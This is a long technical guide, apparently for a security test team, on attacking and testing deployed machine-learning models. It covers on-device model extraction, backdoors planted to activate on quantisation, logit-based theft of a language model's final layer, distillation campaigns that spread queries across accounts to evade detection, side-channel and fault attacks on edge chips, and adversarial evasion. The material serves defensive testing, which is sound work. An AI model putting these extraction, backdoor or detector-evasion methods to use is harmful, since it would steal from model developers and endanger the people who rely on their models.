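Most app models are built only to give answers and can't calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each input or weight would change the output. The most effective attacks need gradients, so attackers have had to work with substitutes. Huang and colleagues describe Smart App Attack, in which researchers identified the public model that a developer had started from and built a close imitation of the app's version. Inputs made with the imitation fooled 38 of 53 Android apps (72%). All 53 used adapted public models, so the result is weak evidence about apps whose developers trained a model from scratch.

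Researchers have since found ways to restore the missing gradients. The tool *REOM* (2024) does this by converting an app's model back into PyTorch, a standard framework for training models. The study behind it, *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, argues that earlier work may have understated the danger because it relied on the weaker indirect attacks. Testers therefore shouldn't count an answers-only format as a defence.

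The weights can also be harmful before anyone alters the shipped file. The backdoor mentioned earlier, which stays inactive until the model is quantised, depends on rounding. Suppose a unit in a network adds up 100 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.06, and activates when the total exceeds 8. If a trigger sets every input to 1, the total is 6 and the unit stays inactive. If a developer then shrinks the model by rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1, every 0.06 becomes 0.1, the same trigger produces a total of 10, and the unit activates. An attacker who trains the original model can choose the weights so that many such rounding errors increase the total.

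The developer who does the rounding may be honest but have taken the full-precision model from a bad source. Huang and colleagues cite only one study of this attack on commercial mobile tools, so it isn't clear how common or reliable it would be in practice. The precaution takes little effort, though. The team should run its security tests on the converted file that it ships, compare that file's answers with the original's on a wide range of inputs, and investigate any large disagreements. Agreement on ordinary pictures doesn't rule out a backdoor, since those pictures may all lack the trigger.

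TYPHON, an attack published in 2026, works on the finished model file. According to Huang and colleagues, it rebuilds a writable model and calculates new values for selected weights without any training. Finding the few weights that matter is hard because the model has a very large number of them and they affect one another. The altered model can carry a backdoor and still do well on ordinary inputs, so it would probably pass a normal accuracy test. The firm should therefore check for tampering by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the one on its bill of materials.

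### How well the defences hold

Huang and colleagues collect the results that developers of defences have reported. The tests used different models and phones, so the rows below can't be ranked against each other.

| Defence | What it does | Reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Renames and rearranges parts of the model | Similarity to the original structure falls to 0.67 | About 1% more time, about 20% more memory, and 3.2 to 59.8 MB of extra package size |
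| DynaMO | Scrambles weights in pairs of operations that cancel out | Weight extraction falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| MMGuard | Ties the model to one app and checks its hash | Stolen or altered models stop working | 449 ms longer start-up on average; worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| TZ-LLM | Runs a whole language model in a trusted execution environment | Protects weights and working data from a compromised operating system | 5.2 to 28.3% longer wait for the first word |
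| ArrowCloak | Disguises weights before sending them to the GPU | Defence 6.5 times better | Overhead of 46% compared with no disguise |
| THEMIS | Adds a watermark | Over 80% success in the evaluated cases | Up to 12.76 percentage points of accuracy where label data is missing |

Encrypting a model is worthwhile even though it doesn't protect the model while it runs. Encryption stops anyone from collecting the model with an automatic sweep of an app store, so an attacker has to work on one app at a time. Nayan and colleagues measured only 0.02 seconds to decrypt a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 phone.

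A deeper problem with obfuscation is that the altered model must still compute the same answers when the app runs, and an attacker can observe that computation. ModelObfuscator is vulnerable to this kind of observation, as its own developers later showed. They built DynaMO in response, which roughly halves the extraction of weights, but the remaining extraction is still a serious loss if the model is valuable.

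A trusted execution environment should protect the model better, but it usually has little memory and poor access to the phone's accelerator. Many designs therefore put only part of the model inside it and run the rest on the GPU with disguised weights.

ArrowMatch showed how such a disguise can fail for language models. Developers often start from a public model and adjust it slightly, so their private weights stay close to the public ones. Each group of weights can be pictured as an arrow. If the disguise multiplies the arrow (3, 4) by a secret number to give (6, 8), the arrow gets longer but still points the same way. An attacker can compare directions with those in the public model, find the matching arrows and work back to the private weights. The researchers who broke the earlier schemes with ArrowMatch also designed a fix, ArrowCloak, which randomises the directions. Others have had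 little time to attack it.

The test team should have the public model that the developer started from, because a test without it could pass a disguise that a real attacker would see through. If the phone supports it, running the whole model in the protected area avoids this problem, and judging by TZ-LLM's figures, the delay may be tolerable. Getting any of these designs to work on real products may be difficult. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results of ShadowNet, an earlier partial design, in an emulated environment, but they couldn't test it on the models they had collected from apps. They describe the manual work of setting it up as huge.

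A watermarked model gives an unusual answer to a secret input. This doesn't prevent theft, but the owner can later query a suspect app and look for that answer. Huang and colleagues warn that a thief may weaken the watermark by converting the model to another framework or by changing how the app handles inputs and outputs. The firm should check whether its watermark survives these changes. It should also check how often unrelated models give the same answer by chance, because a watermark that appears in them would be worse than none in a dispute.

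Research on defending local models has focused more on theft than on most other attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a quarter of the attack papers they reviewed dealt with intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did. These counts don't measure how often attacks happen or how well defences work. Still, a team that picks its defences from this literature will find more help with protecting the developer's intellectual property than with protecting the people who rely on the model.

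### Copying a cloud model through its answers

When a model is hosted in the cloud, the provider keeps the model file. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to copy a model without the file. The attacker sends inputs to the model, collects the outputs and trains a substitute on the pairs, then uses the substitute's mistakes to choose the next inputs. Success is often measured by fidelity, which is how closely the substitute matches the target. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful copy also repeats the target's errors.

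Published success rates depend heavily on what the attacker already has. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024) reports that access to data like the victim's own matters more than the method of choosing queries. A test that gives the attacker part of the original training set may therefore overstate the danger. The overstatement is probably small for a model that detects people on doorsteps, since such pictures are easy to find, but it could change the test's conclusion for a model that analyzes rare medical scans.

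Laboratory results may not carry over to real products. Nayan and colleagues tried to run the ML-Doctor toolkit on eight models from real apps, but none would load. They instead repeated the toolkit's published experiments, which gave accuracies of 92% to 94%.

Providers can watch for suspicious queries, limit what the service returns, or add small errors to its answers. A detector called PRADA looks for unusual patterns across a customer's queries and has often scored 100% in published tests. But Nayan and colleagues note that an attacker can avoid it by sending natural-looking public data. If a provider adds errors, honest customers receive them too. Monitoring doesn't help much with a model on a phone, because the attacker can query it freely without anyone else seeing.

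### What the output scores reveal

An attacker can sometimes recover part of a model's weights directly from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed this for language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), with an argument that needs only linear algebra.

A language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word) by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. Just before that, it has summed up the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state *h* has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The last layer is a table of weights *W* with 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and the scores are

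*z* = *Wh*.

Each answer is thus a list of 100,000 scores computed from only 4,096 numbers. In a smaller case, with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, every list of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane.

Now the attacker sends 5,000 different prompts and writes the score lists side by side in a matrix *Z*. This matrix has 100,000 rows and 5,000 columns, and it equals *WH*, where *H* holds the 5,000 hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of *Z* is at most 4,096. With varied prompts and an ordinary model, it will be exactly 4,096, and the other 904 columns will be weighted sums of 4,096 independent ones.

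The attacker now knows the hidden size, which the provider may have kept secret. With only 3,000 prompts, the rank would have been 3,000, showing only that the hidden size is at least 3,000, so the attacker has to keep adding prompts until the rank stops growing. Real scores are rounded, which makes every column look slightly independent of the others. The attacker therefore computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop after the 4,096th value.

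The same calculation gives most of *W*. The independent directions in *Z* span the same space as the columns of *W*, so the attacker obtains *WG*, where *G* is an unknown invertible table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. More score data cannot determine *G*, because *WG* combined with the hidden state *G*⁻¹*h* gives exactly the same scores. The calculation also reveals nothing about the earlier layers, which hold most of the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models this way for under $20, and confirmed hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048.

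Few services return scores for every token. Those in the study returned log probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they also let customers raise the score of any token. By raising different tokens in turn, a customer could move each one into the top group and see its log probability. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. One countermeasure in the paper is to stop customers from using both features in the same request, which makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

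A provider can calculate how many more requests such a restriction forces an attacker to make. The attacker can find a hidden size of 4,096 from the scores of 5,000 of the 100,000 tokens on each of 5,000 prompts. This would take 5,000 requests if the service returned every score. If it returns five at a time and the attacker uses one as a fixed reference, each request yields four new scores, so one prompt takes about 1,250 requests and the whole attack about 6.25 million. The provider already knows the hidden size, so it can run the attack on its own service and stop when the drop appears in the expected place.

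### Copying by training on the answers

An attacker who wants a capable model may not need the original weights. They can send the model many questions, save the answers, and train another model to answer the same way. This is called distillation, and developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which researchers reproduced performance like that of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with few resources. Matching a model on a chosen set of tasks falls short of copying the whole model, but it may be all a competitor needs.

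Distillation is hard to detect because each request can look like ordinary use. The signs appear across many requests, as a large volume, broad and systematic coverage of a subject, or similar requests from many accounts. An attacker can weaken all of these signs. For example, one million requests from one account would stand out, but an attacker who spreads them over 2,000 accounts sends only 500 from each, which is well below a limit of 10,000 requests per account.

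To test its detection, a provider can have an authorised team run a distillation campaign against its own service without telling the people who monitor traffic. The team should run the campaign in several forms, starting with one busy account and moving on to many quiet ones that mix in everyday questions. At regular intervals, it trains a student model on the answers and records how well the student performs. The provider then knows how much had leaked when the first alarm went off, when someone connected the accounts, and when the answers stopped. The last of these matters most, because an alarm doesn't stop the leak until someone acts on it.

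The team also needs to count false alarms. Suppose a service has 200,000 honest accounts and 2,000 that belong to a campaign. A detector that flags 60% of the campaign's accounts and 1% of the honest ones will flag 1,200 campaign accounts and 2,000 honest ones. Most of the flagged accounts are honest, so a provider that blocks them automatically will mostly block honest customers. Publishers, researchers and companies that test software can all have unusual query patterns for good reasons.

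### When is the protection good enough?

On a device, the team should compare the cost of extraction with the damage that follows. No defence will keep a determined phone owner out forever, so a pass or fail result isn't very informative. Sun and colleagues report that Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. They also estimated that a thief could save $772,040 in development costs, but $725,000 of that is a year's salary for five engineers, and many models need much less engineering.

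If the camera firm's testers take ten working days to extract the summariser, at $1,000 a day, the extraction costs $10,000. A rival who could do the same would save $40,000 if the alternative were paying $50,000 for something similar. The firm could spend more on protection or put less of value in the file. If the summariser is a free public model with a few adjustments, extracting it may already cost more than it is worth. The firm should make a separate estimate for tampering, where the damage depends on how many people would end up running the altered copy. Both estimates should include the cost of repeating the extraction as well as the cost of the first one, because a method that takes ten days to develop may take ten minutes to repeat on the following version.

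For a cloud-hosted model, testers compare the number of queries an attacker needs with the number that go through before the provider notices and acts. Both numbers depend on a stated goal, such as a student model that agrees with the original on 90% of a fixed set of questions. If that takes 400,000 queries and the provider cuts off the campaign after 50,000, the defence has held by a wide margin. If the same campaign spread over 2,000 accounts gets 600,000 queries through, the defence has failed, regardless of how well it did against a single account. The provider should repeat the measurement when better open models appear, since an attacker who starts from a stronger student will probably need fewer queries.

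## Testing chips and boards that an attacker can hold

The camera firm's detector runs on a chip that anyone can get by buying a camera. Unlike a cloud customer, a buyer can open the case, attach probes to the board and take measurements for weeks without anything appearing in the firm's logs.

The firm therefore needs tests that don't apply to its cloud model. It checks whether connectors on the board give access to memory. It measures the chip's power use and electromagnetic radiation while the detector runs, and it disturbs the chip to see whether weights change or security checks fail. On devices with an accelerator, it also checks which memory the accelerator can read and write.

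### Connectors and memory chips

Engineers use a debug port to stop a processor, read its memory and load new software. Factories need the port too, so makers usually leave it on the board and lock it before the product ships. The team should test cameras from regular retail stock, because development boards often have the port unlocked.

Some devices keep the model in a separate memory chip. Locking the processor's debug port doesn't protect that chip, because an attacker can connect to the chip directly. The model on these devices needs to be encrypted, with the key stored inside the processor.

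These checks take a day or two and use cheap equipment. If one of them exposes the detector file, the firm should fix that weakness before paying for radiation measurements, because a thief would take the easier route.

### Measuring leakage

A chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is processing, partly because changing a stored bit takes energy. The changing currents also produce radiation that a probe near the chip can pick up. A trace is one recording of the power use or radiation during an inference.

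Leakage assessment shows whether traces depend on the data at all. A common form compares a fixed input with random ones:

1. Set up the probe and a trigger, so that every recording starts at the same moment of the inference.
2. Choose one fixed input. Feed it to the device many times, mixed in random order with random inputs, so that a slow change such as warming affects both groups equally.
3. At each point in time, calculate the mean *m*, the standard deviation *s* and the number of traces *n* for both groups.
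4. Calculate Welch's *t* for that point: *t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).
5. Flag the point if *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5.

The numerator is the difference between the group means, and the denominator is the difference that noise alone would typically produce. Suppose the means differ by 0.02 and both standard deviations are 0.5. With 10,000 traces per group, *t* is about 2.8 and the device passes. With about 25,300 per group, *t* reaches 4.5, even though the device leaks the same amount.

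Even with 25,300 traces, the test would miss this leak about half the time, because random variation pushes *t* below the threshold as often as above it. With about 53,000 per group, the expected *t* would rise to 6.5 and the test would detect the leak roughly 98% of the time. The team should decide in advance how small a leak it wants to find and calculate the number of traces from that.

The test can also give false alarms. Noise alone exceeds the threshold at about seven points in a million, so a trace with 400,000 points will average about three false alarms. The team should repeat the test with fresh traces and keep only the points that cross the threshold again in the same direction.

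Varying the input shows whether the device leaks information about what it processes, such as a person's picture. To look for leaks of the model, the team varies a weight instead. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) compared a fixed weight with random ones on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer with a GPU, while keeping the inputs the same and the other weights at zero. Their plots used 30,000 traces to show leakage of a weight and 37,000 to show leakage of a bias, a number that the network adds to a weighted sum.

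### Why a pass does not prove safety

A passing result applies only to the probe, position and number of traces used in the test. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, Horvath and colleagues picked up no GPU signal from the chip's surface with their main probe. They got a usable signal with the same probe at nearby capacitors, and with a higher-frequency probe over the chip. A team that used only the main probe over the chip would have passed a device that leaks its weights.

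Drift in the chip's clock can also hide a leak, because the same calculation appears at a different point in each trace and averaging blurs it. Software can realign the traces, but Horvath and colleagues found that their more flexible alignment method also weakened the leakage. They used that method to find the leaking points, then returned to the raw traces and used a simpler one for the attack.

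The test also compares only means, which some defences equalise without removing the leak. Masking, for example, splits each secret value into random parts. A secret bit of 0 might become 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, while a secret bit of 1 becomes 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. Each part averages 0.5 whatever the secret is, so the test shows no difference for either part. But an attacker who combines the two measurements can see whether the parts match. To test a masked device, the team has to combine measurements in the same way.

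A failed test doesn't prove that anyone could steal the model either. Horvath and colleagues point out that the *t*-test detects any difference, including ones an attacker cannot use. But a maker that can still change the design has good reason to investigate a repeatable failure.

### What attackers have recovered from real hardware

The Google Edge TPU is an accelerator for small devices, and Google does not publish its internal design. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered, with 99.91% accuracy, the type, size and other settings of each layer in models running on it. They did not recover the weights. They tested well-known image models, including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50.

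The researchers removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board, which carries the chip, and used a motorised table to move a probe over a grid of 100 positions. They took their measurements where the signal was strongest. They then worked through the model one layer at a time, running candidate layers on the same device and comparing the traces with the target's. Earlier attacks had mostly trained a classifier on known models, so they failed on unfamiliar ones.

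Nelson, writing for the security news site Dark Reading, put the equipment at "many thousands of dollars", which a competitor could afford. The attack also assumes that the attacker can run their own models on the target, which may be a bigger obstacle on a finished product. A camera that accepts only signed models would block the attack, unless measurements from a development board with the same chip were close enough. The researchers told Google about the weakness, according to their university, NC State.

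Horvath and colleagues tried to extract a model's weights, assuming that the attacker already knows the model's structure and owns a second, identical device to practise on. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) addresses the first assumption by using radiation and timing to tell model structures apart, but Kurian and colleagues note that earlier attacks of this kind on the Jetson Nano worked only for known models.

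The attack works because the chip calculates a weighted sum by adding one or a few products at a time, so each intermediate result depends on very few unknown weights. The attacker tries different values for a weight, calculates the intermediate result each would give for many known inputs, and checks which value best predicts the radiation.

In a simplified case, the radiation grows with the number of ones in the binary form of the input multiplied by the weight. For inputs of 3 and 5, a weight of 3 gives 9 and 15, or 1001 and 1111 in binary, so the number of ones rises from two to four. A weight of 5 gives 15 and 25, or 1111 and 11001, so the number falls from four to three. If the radiation is stronger for the second input, 3 is the better guess. In practice, the attacker needs millions of traces because real measurements are so noisy, and has to choose among about 35,000 possible values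 for a 16-bit weight between −5 and 5.

The equipment was a near-field probe and an oscilloscope that took ten billion samples a second. The heat sinks were removed, and an external fan cooled the boards.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Attacker's control of inputs | Must know them | Must also choose them |
| Recording traces | 10 days | 1 day |
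| Aligning traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Calculating each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

In these experiments, up to 20 million traces were enough to recover every weight and bias. Processing 16 inputs at once on the Orin Nano slowed the attack but didn't stop it; recording and aligning the traces took five days.

The experiments recovered weights from filters in the first two layers of EfficientNet, a real image model, but the weights were random rather than trained, and no complete commercial model was copied. At six minutes per weight, one machine would need more than 11 years to recover a million weights, while 100 machines sharing the work evenly would need about six weeks. Horvath and colleagues think a well-funded attacker could recover models of moderate size, which seems fair if the method works as well on deeper layers.

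Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access, which a company that sells cameras cannot do. Keeping the software secret also gave little protection, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, cites the attack as evidence that closed-source GPU platforms are vulnerable too.

Later work attacks harder targets. *Kraken* (2026) extracts weights from Tensor Cores, the parts of newer Nvidia GPUs that do matrix arithmetic. Language models rely heavily on Tensor Cores, which run in parallel and create noise that makes a single calculation harder to isolate. *Kraken* also includes a first study of leakage from language models in the far field, meaning at a distance from the chip, but the study is too preliminary to show that someone could steal a whole model from across a room.

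An influential 2019 attack recovered weights from small chips. Kurian and colleagues report that it did not succeed on a 32-bit microcontroller, even though microcontrollers do less at once than GPUs and should produce traces that are easier to read. *Guess My Weight* (2026) has since described recovering a 32-bit floating-point weight from power measurements, after practice on known values. Recovering one weight is much less than recovering a complete detector, but the camera firm should not rely on the earlier failure as protection.

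Other attacks target users' data. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes a radiation attack that recovers the inputs to an Edge TPU, and gives biometric features and medical images as examples of what such devices process. The risk depends on how hard the data is to get in other ways. Someone can learn what a doorbell camera records by standing in front of it, but the data a fingerprint reader handles is harder to get.

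*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to a small language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The attack uses radiation from the processor to recover information about the model's output and the user's prompt. It needs only passive measurement from close by, so someone might carry it out without owning or opening the device. For a product like this, a leakage test limited to the model's weights would miss the prompts and outputs, which are the most sensitive data.

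Makers can respond with shielding, masking or a randomised order of calculations, but each adds cost and testing is still needed. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to add side-channel protection to existing Edge TPUs, which would help owners who can't replace the chip.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means disturbing a chip to cause an error. Testers do this with a brief drop in voltage, an irregular clock signal, a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. These methods can flip bits, as Rowhammer does, but the tester must have physical access to the hardware.

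The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the chip stores the weight. The eight-bit integer 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the last bit gives 4, which will rarely matter, while flipping the first gives −123. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into 32,768. Quantising weights to integers therefore limits how far a single fault can move a weight, though enough faults can still ruin the model.

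The team can begin without a laboratory by flipping bits in a copy of the detector and measuring its accuracy. It should try both random bits and those likely to do the most harm. Faults in program code matter too. *No TPU Left Behind* cites a 2024 attack by Li and colleagues that degrades models by flipping a single bit of code at runtime.

In the laboratory, the team records what happens after each attempt. Suppose that of 10,000 voltage drops, 9,200 have no effect, 700 restart the camera, 80 trigger an error check, and 20 produce a wrong answer with no warning. An attacker who makes one attempt a second would cause one of these silent failures about every eight minutes, even though they follow just 0.2% of attempts. The report should therefore give the time to a silent failure as well as the percentage.

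The team should also check whether the error survives a restart. A camera that checks the detector's hash only at startup will not detect a weight that changes in memory an hour later. Repeating the check while the camera runs would detect the change. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also list error-correcting memory and voltage detectors among the countermeasures for microcontrollers.

A fault that makes the processor skip a signature check or unlock its debug port puts the whole fleet at risk, because the attacker may then get a key or a model file that works on other cameras. Corrupted weights harm only the camera under attack. If the budget covers only a few days of fault testing, the firm should spend most of that time on the signature check and the debug port lock.

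### Accelerators with too much access to memory

An accelerator can also be a confused deputy, a privileged part of a system that an unprivileged program tricks into acting for it. An operating system stops one app from reading another's memory, but an accelerator often reads and writes memory without those checks. If an app can get the accelerator to use the wrong address, it can reach data that the operating system would have denied it.

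*Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, May 2026) examined accelerators from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found such attacks feasible on six of the seven. It estimates that they affect more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. These figures reflect how widely vendors have used the six accelerators, and an attack on a particular product may still need extra work. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which have the public identifier CVE-2025-66425.

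The cause is a set of shortcuts taken for speed. *Speed Kills*, Danduri's slide deck on the same research, describes memory that the app, the operating system's kernel and the accelerator all share. The app's runtime writes a list of commands to that memory, along with the addresses of the input and output. The driver passes the list to the accelerator, which runs it.

On the main processor, each program has its own page table, a record of which memory it may use. The accelerator in Danduri's example has one set of page tables for all programs and no record of which program sent a command. Vendors may also give the accelerator access to whole regions of memory at once, which saves time on every request. An app can then submit a command containing another app's memory address, and the accelerator lacks the information needed to block it.

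This attack requires an app running on the device rather than a probe. The app may be malicious from the start, or it may be a legitimate one that an attacker has taken over. Danduri reports that corrupting four bytes of an app's memory was enough for the demonstration. So a small bug in one program can expose the others, even if the kernel's memory is protected.

To check a device, the team finds out what memory the accelerator can address and who sets the limits. It reads the driver and the hardware configuration, lists the memory regions open to the accelerator, and compares them with what a single job needs. It then checks whether an input-output memory management unit, or IOMMU, stands between the accelerator and memory. *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* (Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues) explains that the operating system uses this unit to open a region before a transfer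 and close it afterwards. The protection reduces throughput when devices move a lot of data, which gives vendors a reason to loosen it.

Even if the chip's specification lists an IOMMU, the team has to check that it is switched on, that only the kernel can change its settings, and that its limits differ for each program. *ShareMMU* warns of a further risk when many accelerators and programs share the cache that stores address translations. The team also has to check that access ends when a job does, because a cached permission can stay in effect after it has been withdrawn.

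A practical test uses two harmless apps on a development board. One stores a known pattern in its memory, and the other submits a job that points to that memory. The device passes only if it refuses the job and the pattern stays unread and unchanged. The team repeats the test with jobs that try to write to the memory, and with jobs that point to kernel memory set aside for the test or to memory the first app has just released.

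The timing of a driver's checks deserves a separate test. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found in *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms* that Samsung's driver checked a value in shared memory before the accelerator's firmware read it again. An app could change the value in between, which let an attacker bypass the range checks Samsung had added after an earlier flaw. A safer driver copies the commands to memory that the app cannot change, then checks and uses that copy.

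Zhang and colleagues also found that the Samsung firmware had no signature check, and describe flaws in Apple and Qualcomm accelerators. Danduri suggests fixing confused deputies by having the driver inspect every command, though vendors might have to open some of their closed code. Danduri and Machiry's defence, which validates memory access when needed, slowed a simulated system by about 15%, but the slowdown on real products could differ.

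The cameras run only the firm's software, so a confused deputy would matter mainly after someone had already broken in. It is more urgent on a phone, or on a shop's recorder if the owner can install other programs on it.

### Which protections fit a microcontroller

*TinyML Security* (2024), the survey by Huckelberry and colleagues mentioned earlier, also assesses defences other than TLS and secure boot. The table draws on Tsiatsikas and colleagues' summary of the survey's findings.

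| Protection | What it does | Fits a microcontroller? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Refuses software without a valid signature | Yes |
| Read and write protection | Stops a debugger or program from copying or changing chosen memory | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on adversarial examples | Yes; the extra work happens before the model ships |
| Masking | Splits secret values into random parts | Generally too demanding |
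| Obfuscation | Makes the model harder to interpret | Generally too demanding |
| TLS | Encrypts network traffic | Often too demanding |

The defences that fit on a small device do little against a probe. Secure boot and memory locks protect the model file and the firmware, but of the defences in the table, only masking acts directly on radiation and power leaks. A small device can therefore pass every software check and still leak its weights.

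*TinyML Security* says only that TLS "may not be viable" on deeply embedded chips that run models, which is a weaker claim than the summary suggests. The firm should measure its own chip. If the camera has 512 KB of working memory and the detector and picture buffers use 440 KB, a TLS library that needs 50 KB fits with 22 KB to spare. If the detector grew by more than 22 KB, the library would no longer fit. The alternatives are the low-power protocols common on these devices, which often have well-known weaknesses.

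Secure boot also depends on the BootROM, the first code a chip runs. The New Indian Express reported in 2026 that Kaspersky researchers had found a flaw in the BootROM of several Qualcomm chips. Makers normally build this code permanently into the chip, so an ordinary update can't replace it. The bill of materials should therefore record the exact chip version so the firm can find affected cameras quickly.

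### When to pay for a laboratory

A laboratory test makes the most sense when success on one device gives the attacker something that works on many. If the camera firm pays $60,000 for leakage and fault testing, the cost spread over 200,000 cameras is 30 cents each. For a company that sold 400 soil sensors, the same testing would cost $150 per sensor and protect a model that anyone can download for free.

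If each camera has its own key and extracting one costs $30,000, an attacker must spend that much on each household, and few households are worth it. If all 200,000 cameras share one key, $30,000 gives the attacker access to all of them. The firm should give each camera its own key before it books laboratory testing, then use an ordinary software test to confirm that the cloud rejects one camera's key when another camera uses it.

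Separate keys don't protect the detector, because every camera contains the same weights. The firm therefore compares the likely cost of extraction with the value of the model, as it did for the summariser. If the model is worth testing, the firm should test it again whenever it changes the chip or the runtime, since Horvath and colleagues found that implementations of the same calculation differ between layers and hardware. A new compiler setting could also expose a weight that the previous version didn't.

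## Testing models that read cameras and sensors

An attacker who wants to evade the detector only has to walk into the camera's view, while one who measures the chip's radiation has to own the camera. To test evasion, the team alters pictures of people and counts how often the detector still finds them. It then repeats the test on a shipped camera, first with altered files and then with printed patterns. The team also looks for inputs that slow the camera down or drain its battery.

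### Measuring robust accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right both unaltered and under every change the attacker is allowed to make. The team has to state which changes it allows, because enough changes can turn any picture into a picture of something else. A common rule lets the attacker raise or lower each of the picture's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most ε. Researchers often set ε at 8, a change people rarely notice.

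Nobody can try every allowed change, so testers search for a harmful one. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient ∇*L*, which shows whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss. If δ is the change so far and *s* is the step size, each step is

δ ← clip(δ + *s* · sign(∇*L*), −ε, ε).

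Suppose one colour value starts at 120, the step size is 2 and ε is 8. If a higher value raises the loss, the search moves it up to 128 in four steps, and clipping then keeps it from going more than 8 above its starting value. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it back to 126. The search updates every value in the picture at once, and the tester also keeps each one between 0 and 255.

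*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) used this step size and bound for 40 to 60 steps to make detectors report objects that weren't there. In one street scene, the number of detections rose from 7 to 40. Random noise of the same strength left the count almost unchanged at about 7.5 per frame, while the calculated pattern raised it to 10.5. This comparison covered only six frames, but any robustness test should include one like it.

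A harmful change may exist even if PGD doesn't find one. For example, a detector might first round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded result the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. But 119 rounds to 112 and 120 rounds to 128, so changing a value by 1 can have a large effect. An attack that tries different changes and uses the detector's scores to compare them could find such jumps without a gradient.

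In published tests, the choice of attack made a large difference. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that PGD fooled models from real apps 89.03% of the time once the REOM tool had restored their gradients, compared with 10.23% for attacks without gradients. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares some researchers with *TrackFlood*, describes a test of twelve input filters, including JPEG compression and added noise, in which attacks that took the filter into account beat all twelve. Those attacks aimed to push work from a device to the cloud, but a filter meant to protect the detector also needs testing against attacks that take it into account.

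The team should therefore run PGD from several random starting points, at least one attack that needs no gradients, and one designed to defeat whatever defence the detector has. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the detector gets it right under every attack. Suppose the detector gets 940 of 1,000 pictures right and PGD fools it on 500 of those, which leaves 440, a robust accuracy of 44%. A second attack fools it on 300, but 60 of these had survived PGD, so the figure falls to 38%. The true robust accuracy could be lower, because another attack might succeed on some of the remaining 380.

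### Replaying attacks on the shipped model

The firm's data scientists can calculate gradients on the original detector. The cameras run a quantised copy that stores weights as eight-bit integers and outputs only predictions. An attacker who extracts this copy may be able to rebuild its gradients, but the firm can craft adversarial inputs on the original and replay them on a camera.

The replayed picture should go through the same processing as a real one. PGD often produces fractional colour values, so the team rounds them to whole numbers and then runs the altered picture through the camera's own resizing and compression code. These steps can weaken an attack. Gu and colleagues describe a study by Monteuuis and colleagues in which JPEG compression alone almost completely undid three of four attacks on one detector.

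The same study found that attacks still worked after a change of file format, but the survey lists only one of the four, Overload, as also working on models with eight-bit integers. *TrackFlood* created its inputs on the original models and replayed them on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer. The models on the Jetson used 16-bit floating-point numbers, so the results give little evidence of how the attack would perform with the coarser rounding on the firm's cameras.

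Suppose the team takes 1,000 pictures that both versions of the detector get right, alters each one using the original, and replays them all:

| | Fools the shipped version | Doesn't fool the shipped version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the original | 500 | 120 | 620 |
| Doesn't fool the original | 40 | 340 | 380 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

A team that tested only the original version would report 620 successful attacks, including 120 that don't work on the product. It might then spend money fixing a weakness that customers' cameras don't have. To save time, testers may replay only those 620 successes on the shipped version, but they would then count 500 successes and miss the 40 pictures that fool only that version. The success rates also understate the disagreement, since they differ by 8 percentage points but the two versions respond differently to 160 pictures.

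The 340 pictures that fool neither version are only weak evidence of robustness, because the team designed every change to fool the original. The team should also attack the shipped version directly. It could imitate the rounding in software and calculate gradients as if the rounding weren't there, or it could run an attack that doesn't use gradients on the camera itself. If the second attack needs 5,000 tries per picture and the camera handles ten pictures a second, testing 100 of the 340 pictures would take about 14 hours.

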